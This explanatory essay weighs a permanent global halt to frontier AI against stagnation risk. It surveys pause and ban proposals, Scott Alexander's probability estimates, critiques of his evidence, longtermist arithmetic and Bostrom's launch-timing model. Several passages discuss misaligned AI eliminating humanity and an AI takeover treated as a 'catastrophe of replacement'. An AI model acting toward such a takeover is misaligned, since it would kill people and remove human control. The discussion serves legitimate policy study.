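# Would a permanent global halt to frontier AI be worth its cost if technological stagnation is itself an existential risk?

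## What a permanent halt means and how stagnation could be an existential risk

A permanent halt to frontier AI would mean a future without more advanced AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the training and research that produce stronger ones. Continuing to build it carries some chance that it kills everyone or takes the future out of human hands. Some people who take that danger seriously still oppose a permanent halt because they expect a future without stronger AI to go badly too, with growth fading, populations shrinking, and civilisation eventually collapsing or destroying itself. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, has put the chance that a century without AI ends in ruin or steep decline above the chance that AI destroys the world. Others expect life without stronger AI to be ordinary and often good.

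In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing AI development with Russian roulette, because the comparison assumes that declining to play is safe. (Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at practically all mental work.) He prefers to compare it with a risky operation for severe heart disease, where surgery may kill the patient at once but the untreated disease eventually will. The analogy fits individuals, since about 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom's paper concerns the life expectancy of people now alive. But new generations have always replaced the dead, so the analogy extends to civilisation only if a civilisation without superintelligence also faces a fatal threat. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it does.

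As of December 2026, AI can do research-level mathematics and a good deal of professional work, and some of the people building it say they may lose control of it. In September, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making an AI reliably pursue what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that America could not pause because China would not.

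### Pauses, stops and a permanent halt

A permanent halt is a worldwide ban, never lifted, on making AI more capable. A pause is a stop or slowdown meant to end on a set date or when some condition is met. Most public debate has been about pauses, and the proposals differ a good deal.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published the best-known proposal for a pause, an open letter calling for six months without training any model larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other research and products already on the market would continue. Critics replied that labs need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. They also argued that chips would keep improving in the meantime, so capabilities might jump when training resumed, and that any rival who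 ignored the pause would catch up.

In a pause timed for safety research, the leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, when alignment researchers have the most advanced models to study, and resume by the time less careful rivals catch up. Nobody knows when AI will become dangerous or how long rivals would take to catch up. A regulatory pause lasts until a government has an agency able to inspect new models and approve or refuse them. Development then continues under licence, though a strict enough agency could in effect extend the pause.

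People easily confuse a permanent halt with an indefinite one, which simply has no end date. Whether a halt is permanent depends on how long it actually lasts, not on its written terms. Governments can sign a treaty of unlimited duration and dissolve it after fifteen years, or renew a six-month pause so many times that it becomes permanent in practice.

The version of a permanent halt that matters most for the argument about stagnation keeps existing models legal. People could go on using them, building products on them and introducing them in hospitals, offices and schools. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, are the best-known advocates of a ban. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this kind of halt. Under their proposal, ChatGPT would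 remain available but change less often. They would also exempt medical AI, under oversight, as long as it was not dangerously general.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes limits on the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. The draft agreement bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough to ban a repeat of the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A halt on these terms would keep the best existing models in use but prevent anyone from training replacements at the same scale.

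It is less clear whether a halt would cover adapting an existing model than whether it would cover using one. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, counts fine-tuning as training, and so limits it, because it changes a finished model's internal parameters. The draft does not count prompting, which changes only the instructions a model receives. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that somebody might discover new ways of prompting that make an old model perform much better, and they want an international agency to keep testing for this. So existing models could still improve somewhat, even under a strict halt.

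### Who wants a halt, and when it would end

The draft treaty has unlimited duration, like the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips as it leaves. If other states have credible evidence afterwards that it is trying to build superintelligence, they may still act against it, with military force as a last resort. The parties hold a review conference every three years. All parties must agree to any change to the treaty's main text, while a majority on a fifteen-member council can adjust the technical limits.

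Yudkowsky and Soares do not want a permanent halt. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they argue that it can't and shouldn't: researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to make AI, or somebody would get around the ban, and keeping humanity where it is now would be a poor choice even if it were possible. They hope biotechnology will produce people smart enough to solve alignment. They want those people to have years or decades to do it, as they write in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, and to build a safe superintelligence. MIRI took the same position in a 2024 report. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile opinion piece in Truthdig, quotes the report's statement that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic".

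None of this is in the treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares left out any account of how AI development might resume, reasoning that states can agree to stop without agreeing on what comes next. That is sensible diplomacy, but it means the treaty provides no way out of the halt except withdrawal and unanimous amendment. Any other exit is only something the drafters intend. Scher and colleagues are more explicit about when the halt would end. They would postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they say could take decades.

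In October 2025, a broader coalition of scientists and public figures asked for something looser in the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

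The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, prefers a delay with a timetable. In its scenario *AI 2040*, also called Plan A and published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years after it would otherwise have arrived. Scott Alexander (2026), who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would together raise a shared limit on AI capability, then hold it for some years at about the level of the best human minds and use AIs of that level to work on alignment.

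One prominent proposal does include a permanent ban. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, with no stated way to lift the ban, and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator has safety rules in place, according to the Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. For the rest of the world, the bill relies on international agreements and export controls. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to want superintelligence banned outright.

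In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might find that some models already in use fit this definition. The new agency would then supervise their destruction, so the bill would go further than a halt that leaves existing models in use. Some activists ask governments to destroy every general-purpose model and permanently forbid new ones.

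Few people, then, ask for a permanent halt. The possibility still matters, mainly because the conditions for ending a halt may never be met. Scientists may never agree that a machine nobody has built is safe, and voters may never want it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment stays unsolved. Bans can also remain in place after the reasons for them are gone. Anyone who supports a conditional halt therefore needs some idea of how bad it would be if the condition were never met.

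Most of these proposals name superintelligence rather than frontier AI as a whole, but in practice a careful ban on superintelligence also stops most of the development leading to it. Nobody knows how much further training would produce a superintelligence, so the draft treaty also forbids whatever "materially advance[s]" towards one.

### Two claims about stagnation

Stagnation means that technology and income per person grow little or not at all for a very long time. Economists use the narrower term "secular stagnation", which Alvin Hansen introduced in the 1930s and Lawrence Summers revived in 2013, for chronically weak demand. People want to save more than firms want to invest, so the economy produces less than it could, and governments can counter this with spending. In arguments about AI, people use "secular stagnation" loosely to mean slowing innovation, where the amount an economy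 could produce stops rising. Stimulus spending won't supply the new ideas needed to raise it.

Whether stagnation could be an existential risk depends first on what counts as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), he distinguishes three kinds: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form. A collapse must be global and irreversible to count, according to the EA Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe*, so a dark age that ends after some centuries does not qualify, however many people die in it.

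People who call stagnation an existential risk may mean that it would cause a catastrophe of this kind. A world that stops advancing might stay exposed to engineered pandemics or nuclear war so long that one of them destroys it, or its population and institutions might decay until they can't be rebuilt. Evidence about growth, birth rates, weapons and past collapses bears on this prediction. Stagnation need not be permanent for the prediction to come true, since a century might be enough.

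They may instead mean that permanent stagnation is itself the catastrophe, even if nobody dies of it. Humanity could live in reasonable comfort on one planet for a hundred thousand years and never cure ageing or settle another star system. The EA Forum entry covers such a case, since a species can survive indefinitely and still fail to realise its potential. This claim is mostly about value, so evidence that a stagnant world would be safe cannot refute it. It holds only if the stagnation is permanent, because a civilisation that resumes its progress after five hundred years has lost time and perhaps little else. It also depends on the factual premise that people could not reach most of their potential by other means, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

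Ord's categories fit that second case awkwardly. He describes the locked-in dystopia as having little or no value, which isn't true of a world with decent schools and hospitals. Such a world counts as a catastrophe only when compared with what humanity might otherwise have achieved, and how to make that comparison is unsettled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) asks whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. The choice matters for a halt. A ban that later generations could lift destroys no potential, but if they are very unlikely to lift it, much of the expected value may be lost as soon as the ban begins.

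## The view that civilisation declines or destroys itself without AI

Although Scott Alexander worries about AI, he argues against a permanent halt because he expects the future to be "short and grim" if AI never arrives. He made this prediction in *Pause For Thought*, an October 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten about a debate on pausing AI. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism had hosted the debate the month before, and its participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would help.

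### How the decline would happen

He thinks the most likely end is that people kill themselves off with synthetic biology, the engineering of genes and organisms. He gives this only one sentence, but the usual argument is that as biotechnology gets cheaper and spreads, more people each year could make a pathogen worse than any natural one, and only one of them needs to release it. A ban on stronger AI would deny those people its help, but they would still have existing labs and knowledge.

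If no pandemic kills everyone, Alexander expects a slower decline in which technology and the economy stagnate, politics becomes more authoritarian and more subject to mobs, and birth rates collapse. He also lists dysgenics, the contested claim that average inherited intelligence falls because educated people have fewer children. Together, he thinks, these trends would impoverish the world and speed up the decay of its institutions. He doesn't explain how one trend would worsen another, but some links are easy to see. Fewer young workers would have to support more retired people. In an economy that has stopped growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, which makes tolerant politics harder to sustain.

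Alexander had already given a reason for the stagnation in Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (August 2022). The number of researchers has grown about tenfold since the early 1900s, while science has moved at the same pace or a little slower. Alexander thinks this is because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If keeping science at a steady pace takes ten times as many researchers each century, science would be about ten times slower after a hundred years without that increase. He admits the number is "probably way off". A 30% fall in the population of educated countries would then cut innovation from 10% of today's rate to 7%, so on this account the slowdown comes mostly from harder problems rather than population decline.

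Alexander says he doesn't spend much time worrying about any of this. He thinks the slow trends would take a few generations to reach a crisis, and he expects technology, specifically AI, to "flip the gameboard" well before then. That is also why he fears a ban on AI. The only other technology he knows of that could have that effect is genetic enhancement, which he thinks is even easier to ban. If governments ban both, the slow trends will have time to reach a crisis. Someone who is relaxed about falling birth rates because they expect powerful AI could therefore be alarmed about them if AI were banned.

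A halt to AI would not by itself ban genetic enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the halt, are counting on biotechnology to produce people clever enough to end the halt safely. Alexander's prediction applies in full only if governments also ban genetic enhancement, or if enhancement doesn't work.

The ban would also have to last, and in 2023 he doubted that it could. Chips and training methods keep improving, so people might one day train a dangerous model on a laptop, and he didn't think governments would be willing to police laptops. He tried an online tool for predicting the singularity, the point after which technological change makes the future impossible to forecast. It gave 2040, and restricting computing power as severely as the settings allowed delayed the date only to 2070.

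Matthew Barnett, who had taken part in the debate, thought Alexander was inconsistent to take social decline seriously but dismiss a worldwide ban on AI, which Barnett considered no crazier a prediction. Alexander answered that governments often stop things unintentionally by making them annoying. He pointed out that California has effectively banned building houses without becoming a police state. Rules might slow chips and algorithms so much that civilisation loses the ability to advance before anyone can train AI on a laptop. The halt would then be permanent, even though nobody had chosen that. This would surprise Alexander, but he thinks it more likely than a global police state.

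### What the percentages cover

In 2023 Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. Without AI, he thought it more than 50% likely that humanity would end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years.

The larger figure includes much milder outcomes than the smaller one. Venezuela's economy shrank by more than half in the 2010s and millions left, but the country could still recover. A world in that condition, or heading for it, would have suffered an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense only if the decline became irreversible. Alexander didn't say how the 50% divides between death and decline, so we can't tell from it how likely he thought extinction was.

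He also did not take 20% being less than 50% as a reason to speed up AI. He wrote that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much more likely to go well and would add little to the risk of collapse. He was willing to try either a pause timed for safety research or a regulatory pause. He wanted a strong version if other countries would join, and otherwise a weaker one that would not let hostile countries catch up. He feared a halt long enough for the slow trends to mature.

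In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander estimated the risks of a thirty-year AI pause. He gave a 5% chance that people destroy themselves with bioweapons in that time, 5% that they do so with nuclear weapons, and 5% that society declines "into oblivion". He called these numbers fake, and invented them because he took the risk seriously enough to want some.

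If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, so the chance that at least one occurs is about 14%. Extending this to a century requires an assumption about the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. If that rate is constant, it is about 0.5% a year, and the chance of a catastrophe over a hundred years is 1 − 0.857^(100/30), or about 40%.

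| Length of halt | Any one danger alone | Bioweapons and nuclear war | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 30 years (Alexander's 5% each) | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 100 years | 16% | 29% | 40% |

Alexander doesn't assume a constant rate, and his 2023 argument gives a reason to doubt one, since trends that take generations to reach a crisis should do less harm in the first thirty years than later. If the rate for social decline doubled after year thirty, the total for the century would rise to about 47%. Better vaccines or a lasting nuclear settlement would lower that total.

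This 40% and the earlier 50% cover different outcomes, so the lower number doesn't show that Alexander has become more hopeful. The 2023 figure includes a decline towards conditions like Venezuela's, while the 2026 one includes only people destroying themselves. The 2023 figure is also for a world that never gets AI, and the 2026 figures are for one that gets it after thirty years. "Without AI" has changed its meaning too, since a ban in 2023 would have stopped at about the level of GPT-4 and a ban now would leave people with far more capable models. Alexander does seem to have changed his mind about the causes, since he once thought bioweapons were the most likely one and now gives the same odds to social decline and to nuclear war, which his 2023 list left out.

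Alexander remarks that the risks of a thirty-year pause are almost as high as his estimate of doom from AI, which is still 20%. That is the chance that the first AIs too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a war or bioweapon on the way to superintelligence. The combined risk is 44% (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%), which is closer to what Ord means by existential catastrophe. At a constant 0.5% a year, the cumulative risk under a halt would take a little over forty years to reach 20% and more than a century to reach 44%.

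After a pause, unlike a permanent halt, the world still has to face the risk from AI. Alexander's figures help explain why he calls pauses of about five years "no-brainers". A five-year pause carries about a 2.5% risk from other dangers, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk of doom from AI from 20% to 18%. A thirty-year pause would have to lower it to about 7% to break even.

Alexander writes that a pause might help alignment only a little and would mostly delay the danger, though he also puts a difference of 20 percentage points between an excellent alignment team with years to work and a mediocre, rushed one, which might suggest a larger benefit. If a pause would help only a little, thirty years is too long if survival is all that counts. He still thinks a pause of that length would probably do more good than harm, partly because it might make lesser catastrophes such as dictatorship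 less likely and partly because it might end early.

### The criticism of his evidence

In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander supported his claim about decline with links to six sources. David Mathers reviewed each one in the comments on the EA Forum's copy of the post and concluded that they came nowhere near showing a significant risk of ending up like Venezuela. He thought it irresponsible of someone with Alexander's influence to suggest that they did.

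One source was about technology advancing more slowly. Mathers pointed out that a slowdown is neither collapse nor regression, and could contribute to a collapse only if there were other reasons to expect one. Another source was about cost disease, the tendency of services such as teaching and nursing to become more expensive, which has coexisted with two centuries of growth. A second commenter went further and argued that growth causes cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in some industries, wages rise everywhere, so services whose productivity rises slowly cost more. An economy stagnating in every industry would not have this problem, so rising costs are an odd warning sign of stagnation.

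The three political sources were also weak. Mathers described one as a blog post about how some definitions of democracy are totalitarian in theory, with no argument that totalitarianism was becoming more likely. Another discussed American liberals who want to shut down dissent. Mathers replied that people have seldom been free to say what they like in the past 200 years, and growth continued anyway, including in the Soviet Union and in China since the early 1980s. Those two examples are weaker than they look, because both countries could copy methods invented in freer countries, and a world that was illiberal everywhere would have nobody to copy. Still, Alexander needed to show that intolerance leads to decline, and his source contained no argument that it does. The third source was an abstract discussion of whether competition between governments would improve their policies.

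Most of Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on fertility argues against worrying. He calls the idea that underpopulation could cause extinction "100% false", citing projections in which world population keeps rising until about 2100 and then takes centuries to fall below its present level. By 2100, China would shrink from 1.4 billion people to 800 million and Japan from 125 million to 70 million, but immigration would raise the United States from 330 million to 430 million. He expects an ageing population to bring later retirement and higher wages. On dysgenics, he uses an estimate from Iceland of about 0.3 IQ points lost per decade, which would put the American average at 97.5 in 2100.

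Mathers didn't mention that Alexander ends the essay by conceding that his arguments may sound half-hearted and giving what he calls his real one, that "2100 is not a real year". Alexander thinks AI or genetic engineering will probably have transformed everything by then, and he puts the chance that neither will at 5–10%. Part of his reassurance therefore depends on the technology that a permanent halt would remove.

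The population projections take no account of superintelligence, and neither does his denial that low birth rates could drive humanity extinct. In an appendix, he extends present trends to 2250 without any technological transformation. In that projection, the American population reaches about a billion because the Amish, who have about seven children per family, and Orthodox Jews multiply so fast. He is partly joking, but groups with large families do make up a growing share of any population that is otherwise shrinking.

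### What survives without the links

Mathers disputed only the prediction of decline, so his criticism doesn't apply to the prediction about engineered pandemics. The 2026 figures give bioweapons and nuclear war alone a 10% chance of destroying civilisation within thirty years and a 29% chance within a century. Someone who rejects the fear of social decline could still accept those numbers and think a permanent halt very dangerous. But these estimates are one man's guesses, and independent forecasts of pandemics and war are a better guide.

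It also remains true that a permanent halt would rule out a rescue by AI. Anyone who has been ignoring a slow problem because they expect AI to solve it should look at that problem again before supporting a halt. How much this matters depends on how bad the problem is. Alexander's account of science slowing tenfold in a century is a respectable reason to expect stagnation, and some economists' models of growth with a falling population would strengthen it. He gives much less support for the claim that stagnation would lead to failing institutions and a poorer world.

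AI can prevent this decline only if AI itself goes well. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, asked Alexander to consider what follows if nobody ever solves alignment, especially since he expects decline without AI. In that case, building AI would replace a possible decline with a probable catastrophe. His 20% estimate already includes some chance that alignment is never solved, so the objection is strongest for people who think 20% is far too low.

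Alexander does not appear to have answered Mathers. In his exchange with Barnett, he defended only the claim that a ban might last and did not address Barnett's doubts about the decline. Another commenter on the 2023 post asked him to justify both the 20% and the 50%. He has since set out arguments for and against his estimate of the risk from AI at length in Astral Codex Ten, but he gives no reasons for the three 5% figures.

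## The view that permanent stagnation forfeits most of what people could gain

People can oppose a permanent halt because of what humanity would miss, even if they reject Alexander's predictions and expect a world without stronger AI to stay peaceful and fairly rich for a very long time. If we count everybody who might ever live, the loss could be nearly as large as that from extinction. If we count only people alive today, the loss is the medicine that superintelligence might have given them before they grew old and died. These two arguments rest on different values and imply very different answers about how bad a temporary halt would be.

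### The loss to the long-run future

Longtermists hold that future people matter, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that we can affect how their future goes. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, compares two futures. In the first, misaligned AI kills everyone this century, so the future has no value. In the second, people are too afraid of AI to build it. They live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as they do now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them. They never reach the stars, and they achieve perhaps a billionth of what was possible. On this view, the second future is hardly better than the first when compared with one that achieves half of what was possible.

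Counting lives gives an even smaller fraction than the illustrative billionth. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and assumed that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people. Earth has about 10¹⁰ people now, so it could support one part in 10¹³ of that population. It would also support them for only 100,000 years, while galaxies last for billions of years.

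Numbers like these heavily favor launching superintelligence over a permanent halt. Suppose the only options are to launch now or never, and that a successful launch achieves half of what is possible. If a halted world achieves a billionth, launching has the higher expected value unless the chance of failure exceeds 1 − 10⁻⁹/0.5, or 99.9999998%. Hardly anyone thinks failure is that likely. But if a halted world could achieve a tenth of what is possible, the threshold drops to 80%, and some people think the chance of failure is higher than that. The case for launching therefore depends heavily on how much people could achieve without advanced AI.

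### Why a long delay costs so little

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should care about safety far more than speed. He calculates that each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives, even if all future people are biological. But he also finds that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

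If a successful civilisation would last T years, a delay of D years loses about D/T of its value. Cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point gains a hundredth of that value, so it makes up for a delay of up to a hundredth of T. If T is a billion years, which is low for the life of a galaxy, that delay is 10 million years. A halt of one century would lose a ten-millionth of the future's value, and lowering the risk from AI by 0.00001 of a percentage point would make up for it. In a permanent halt, D is as large as T, so nearly all the value is lost.

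The 2003 paper and the 2025 post therefore agree that a finite delay loses little of what people could gain and a permanent one loses most of it, although one recommends patience and the other warns against a moratorium. The EA Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes that the phrase properly means the loss from expanding late, but that writers mostly use it for the loss from never expanding. As a result, an argument against a permanent halt can be mistaken for an argument against a pause.

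The calculation assumes that civilisation survives the wait and then resumes. A halt with a one-in-twenty chance of never ending would forfeit about as much expected value as a one-in-twenty chance of extinction, and more than a million-year delay that was certain to end. A longtermist should therefore worry much more about whether a halt might become permanent than about its planned length.

### Would the halt last, and does a great future need AI?

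The 2025 post claims only that moratoriums make permanent stagnation more likely, and gives no reason to think that a ban would last 100,000 years. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) offers a mechanism. Wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on growing investment and on Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips. Investment depends on momentum, and investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a period when funding for the field dries up, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress.

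That is a decent argument that a short pause could turn into a long one, but it doesn't show that the pause would be permanent. If chips keep improving, AI gets cheaper to build even without a boom, and by the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*, waiting a century for the next boom would lose a negligible share of what people could gain. A ban lasting thousands of years would also have to hold against every government, company and sect that stood to gain by breaking it, and any group that broke it and prospered would tend to outgrow the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a ban to fail eventually for much the same reason.

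A halt could more easily become permanent, though, if something destroyed civilisation before anyone lifted the ban. The world in the 2025 post ends this way, with a supervolcano or an asteroid, but 100,000 years is plenty of time for people to change their minds about AI first. The danger is much greater if engineered pandemics or nuclear war could destroy civilisation within a few centuries. So the argument from lost potential can show that endless stagnation would be bad without assuming a collapse, but it relies on the possibility of one to show that a halt might never end.

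The post gives three reasons why a great future would need advanced AI. Some scientific projects might take unaided people thousands of years. Managing biotechnology and defending the planet from asteroids may take better prediction and coordination than people are capable of. Settling other stars would almost certainly require machines that act on their own, since nobody on Earth can steer a probe light years away.

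The first reason shows only that progress would be slow, and on this view a delay loses very little. If a project takes 10,000 years without AI, the delay loses about a thousandth of one percent of a billion-year future. The second matters more, because people have to survive those years. It would be decisive if no human effort could manage the dangers, but the post says only that managing them "may require" more than unassisted human abilities. The third is the most plausible, but it requires capable autonomous machines rather than superintelligence, and the post counts any agent with planning ability and strategic awareness as advanced AI. Some existing models can plan and carry out long tasks, so a halt that kept them would leave people with part of what the post says they need.

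Another route is Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to make people smarter through biotechnology. The post denies that anything like this is practical without AI but doesn't examine the plan. The long-run argument succeeds only if these other routes fail for as long as the species lasts, and nobody has shown that they would.

### Whether AI successors would make up the loss

The trade-off in launching AI changes if an AI that killed everyone could go on to settle the galaxies itself. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says the argument in *Astronomical Waste* applies much better to an asteroid, which would leave a lifeless planet, than to AI. He calls an AI takeover a catastrophe of replacement, in which eight billion people would die, which he agrees would be terrible, but intelligence from Earth would still have its future.

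If AIs would settle the stars after a takeover, the argument from lost potential makes a permanent halt look worse than a takeover, since after a halt nobody would settle them. This conclusion holds only if the AIs' lives would be worth having. Barnett thinks sophisticated AIs would matter morally and that being biological doesn't give a creature special moral status. Someone who expects the AIs to feel nothing, or to fill the galaxies with things no person would value, will count a takeover as a total loss.

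Barnett doubts that anyone can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and thinks people should decide about AI by its effects on those now alive. His doubt weakens the long-run argument for caution, as he intends, but also weakens the one against a permanent halt just as much.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Counting deaths supports both choices. With eight billion people alive, a ten-point cut saves 800 million lives on average, while about 62 million people die in a year. A one-point cut saves 80 million, while about 620 million people die in ten years (Barnett says nearly a billion). AI might not save all of those people, but it would only have to save more than 80 million of them to justify refusing the ten-year delay.

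### The gain to people now alive

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom works out the case for existing people in detail. He adopts a person-affecting view, on which we should judge the choice by how it affects people who already exist, and the absence of future generations is no loss in itself. He had noted in 2003 that such a view gives speed more weight, because people have to stay alive until the new technology arrives. Longtermists would count even a long delay as almost no loss, but someone aged fifty would die before a hundred-year halt ended and so lose everything that AI might have provided, just as they would under a permanent halt.

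His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which he gets by subtracting the median age (a little over 30) from global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average.

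Let x be the chance that launching kills everyone at once. Launching then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 further years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general condition allows for life getting better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

Here m₀ is the chance of dying per year without superintelligence, and m₁ is the chance per year after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. When the chance of dying stays constant, average remaining life is one divided by that chance, so remaining lives of 40 and 1,400 years give m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. Launching is better than never launching when (1 − x) · q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, both measured in quality-adjusted years, and rearranging this gives the condition. If a year of life after the launch were twice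 as good as a year now, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%.

The result depends heavily on rejuvenation. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Doubling the quality of life as well would raise it to 67%. Even 33% is higher than Alexander's 20% chance of doom, so at his odds launching would still be better than a permanent halt with this much smaller medical gain, if only existing people's years of life count.

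### How long existing people should wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never. In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. The risk starts at p₀ and falls by a constant fraction g each year, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). Waiting lowers the risk of the launch but some people die before it happens. Average remaining life is highest at

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

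or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. These are some of the waits that follow from it:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

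The formula implies that people should launch once the risk has dropped to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever it was at the start. That threshold is about 3% if researchers halve the risk every year, 19% if they cut it by a tenth each year, and 69% if they cut it by a hundredth. At the slowest of these rates, another year of work reduces the risk so little that the people who would die during the year lose more than the survivors gain. Very fast and very slow progress can therefore both favour an early launch. Under the model, never launching is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety barely improves.

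These waits are probably too short, because the model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. At 170,000 deaths a day in a population of about eight billion, the real figure is roughly 0.8%, since most people with decades left are young and unlikely to die soon. The average of 40 years left can still be right, so the 97% threshold doesn't change, but fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes. In the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using the real death rate lowers the stopping point from a risk of 19% to about 6 or 7%, and lengthens the best wait from eight months to around ten years.

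Bostrom also adjusts his model for people's preferences and circumstances. Valuing distant years less than near ones generally lengthens the optimal wait before launch, since most of the benefit of a 1,400-year life lies far off. But it can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people want that life soon. Aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens the wait. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A policy that gives priority to the worst off would also favor an earlier launch.

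His more elaborate model divides the wait into two phases. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, and they make moderate progress on safety. Once they have the system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their work, so safety improves quickly for some months or a year before the easy gains run out. In this model, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years after the system is built, and in some cases to speed up beforehand, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests improve the plan further, since people can launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing.

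That is advice against a permanent halt or a halt today, but in favour of a pause later. It assumes that somebody can impose a well-timed pause and end it on schedule. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong, including turning into a permanent ban.

### Objections to the model

The obvious complaint is that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom openly restricts it to existing people and leaves the rest for later work. When readers objected, he answered that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole truth, that it could be one part of a better mixed view, and that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. That last point is true, but people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

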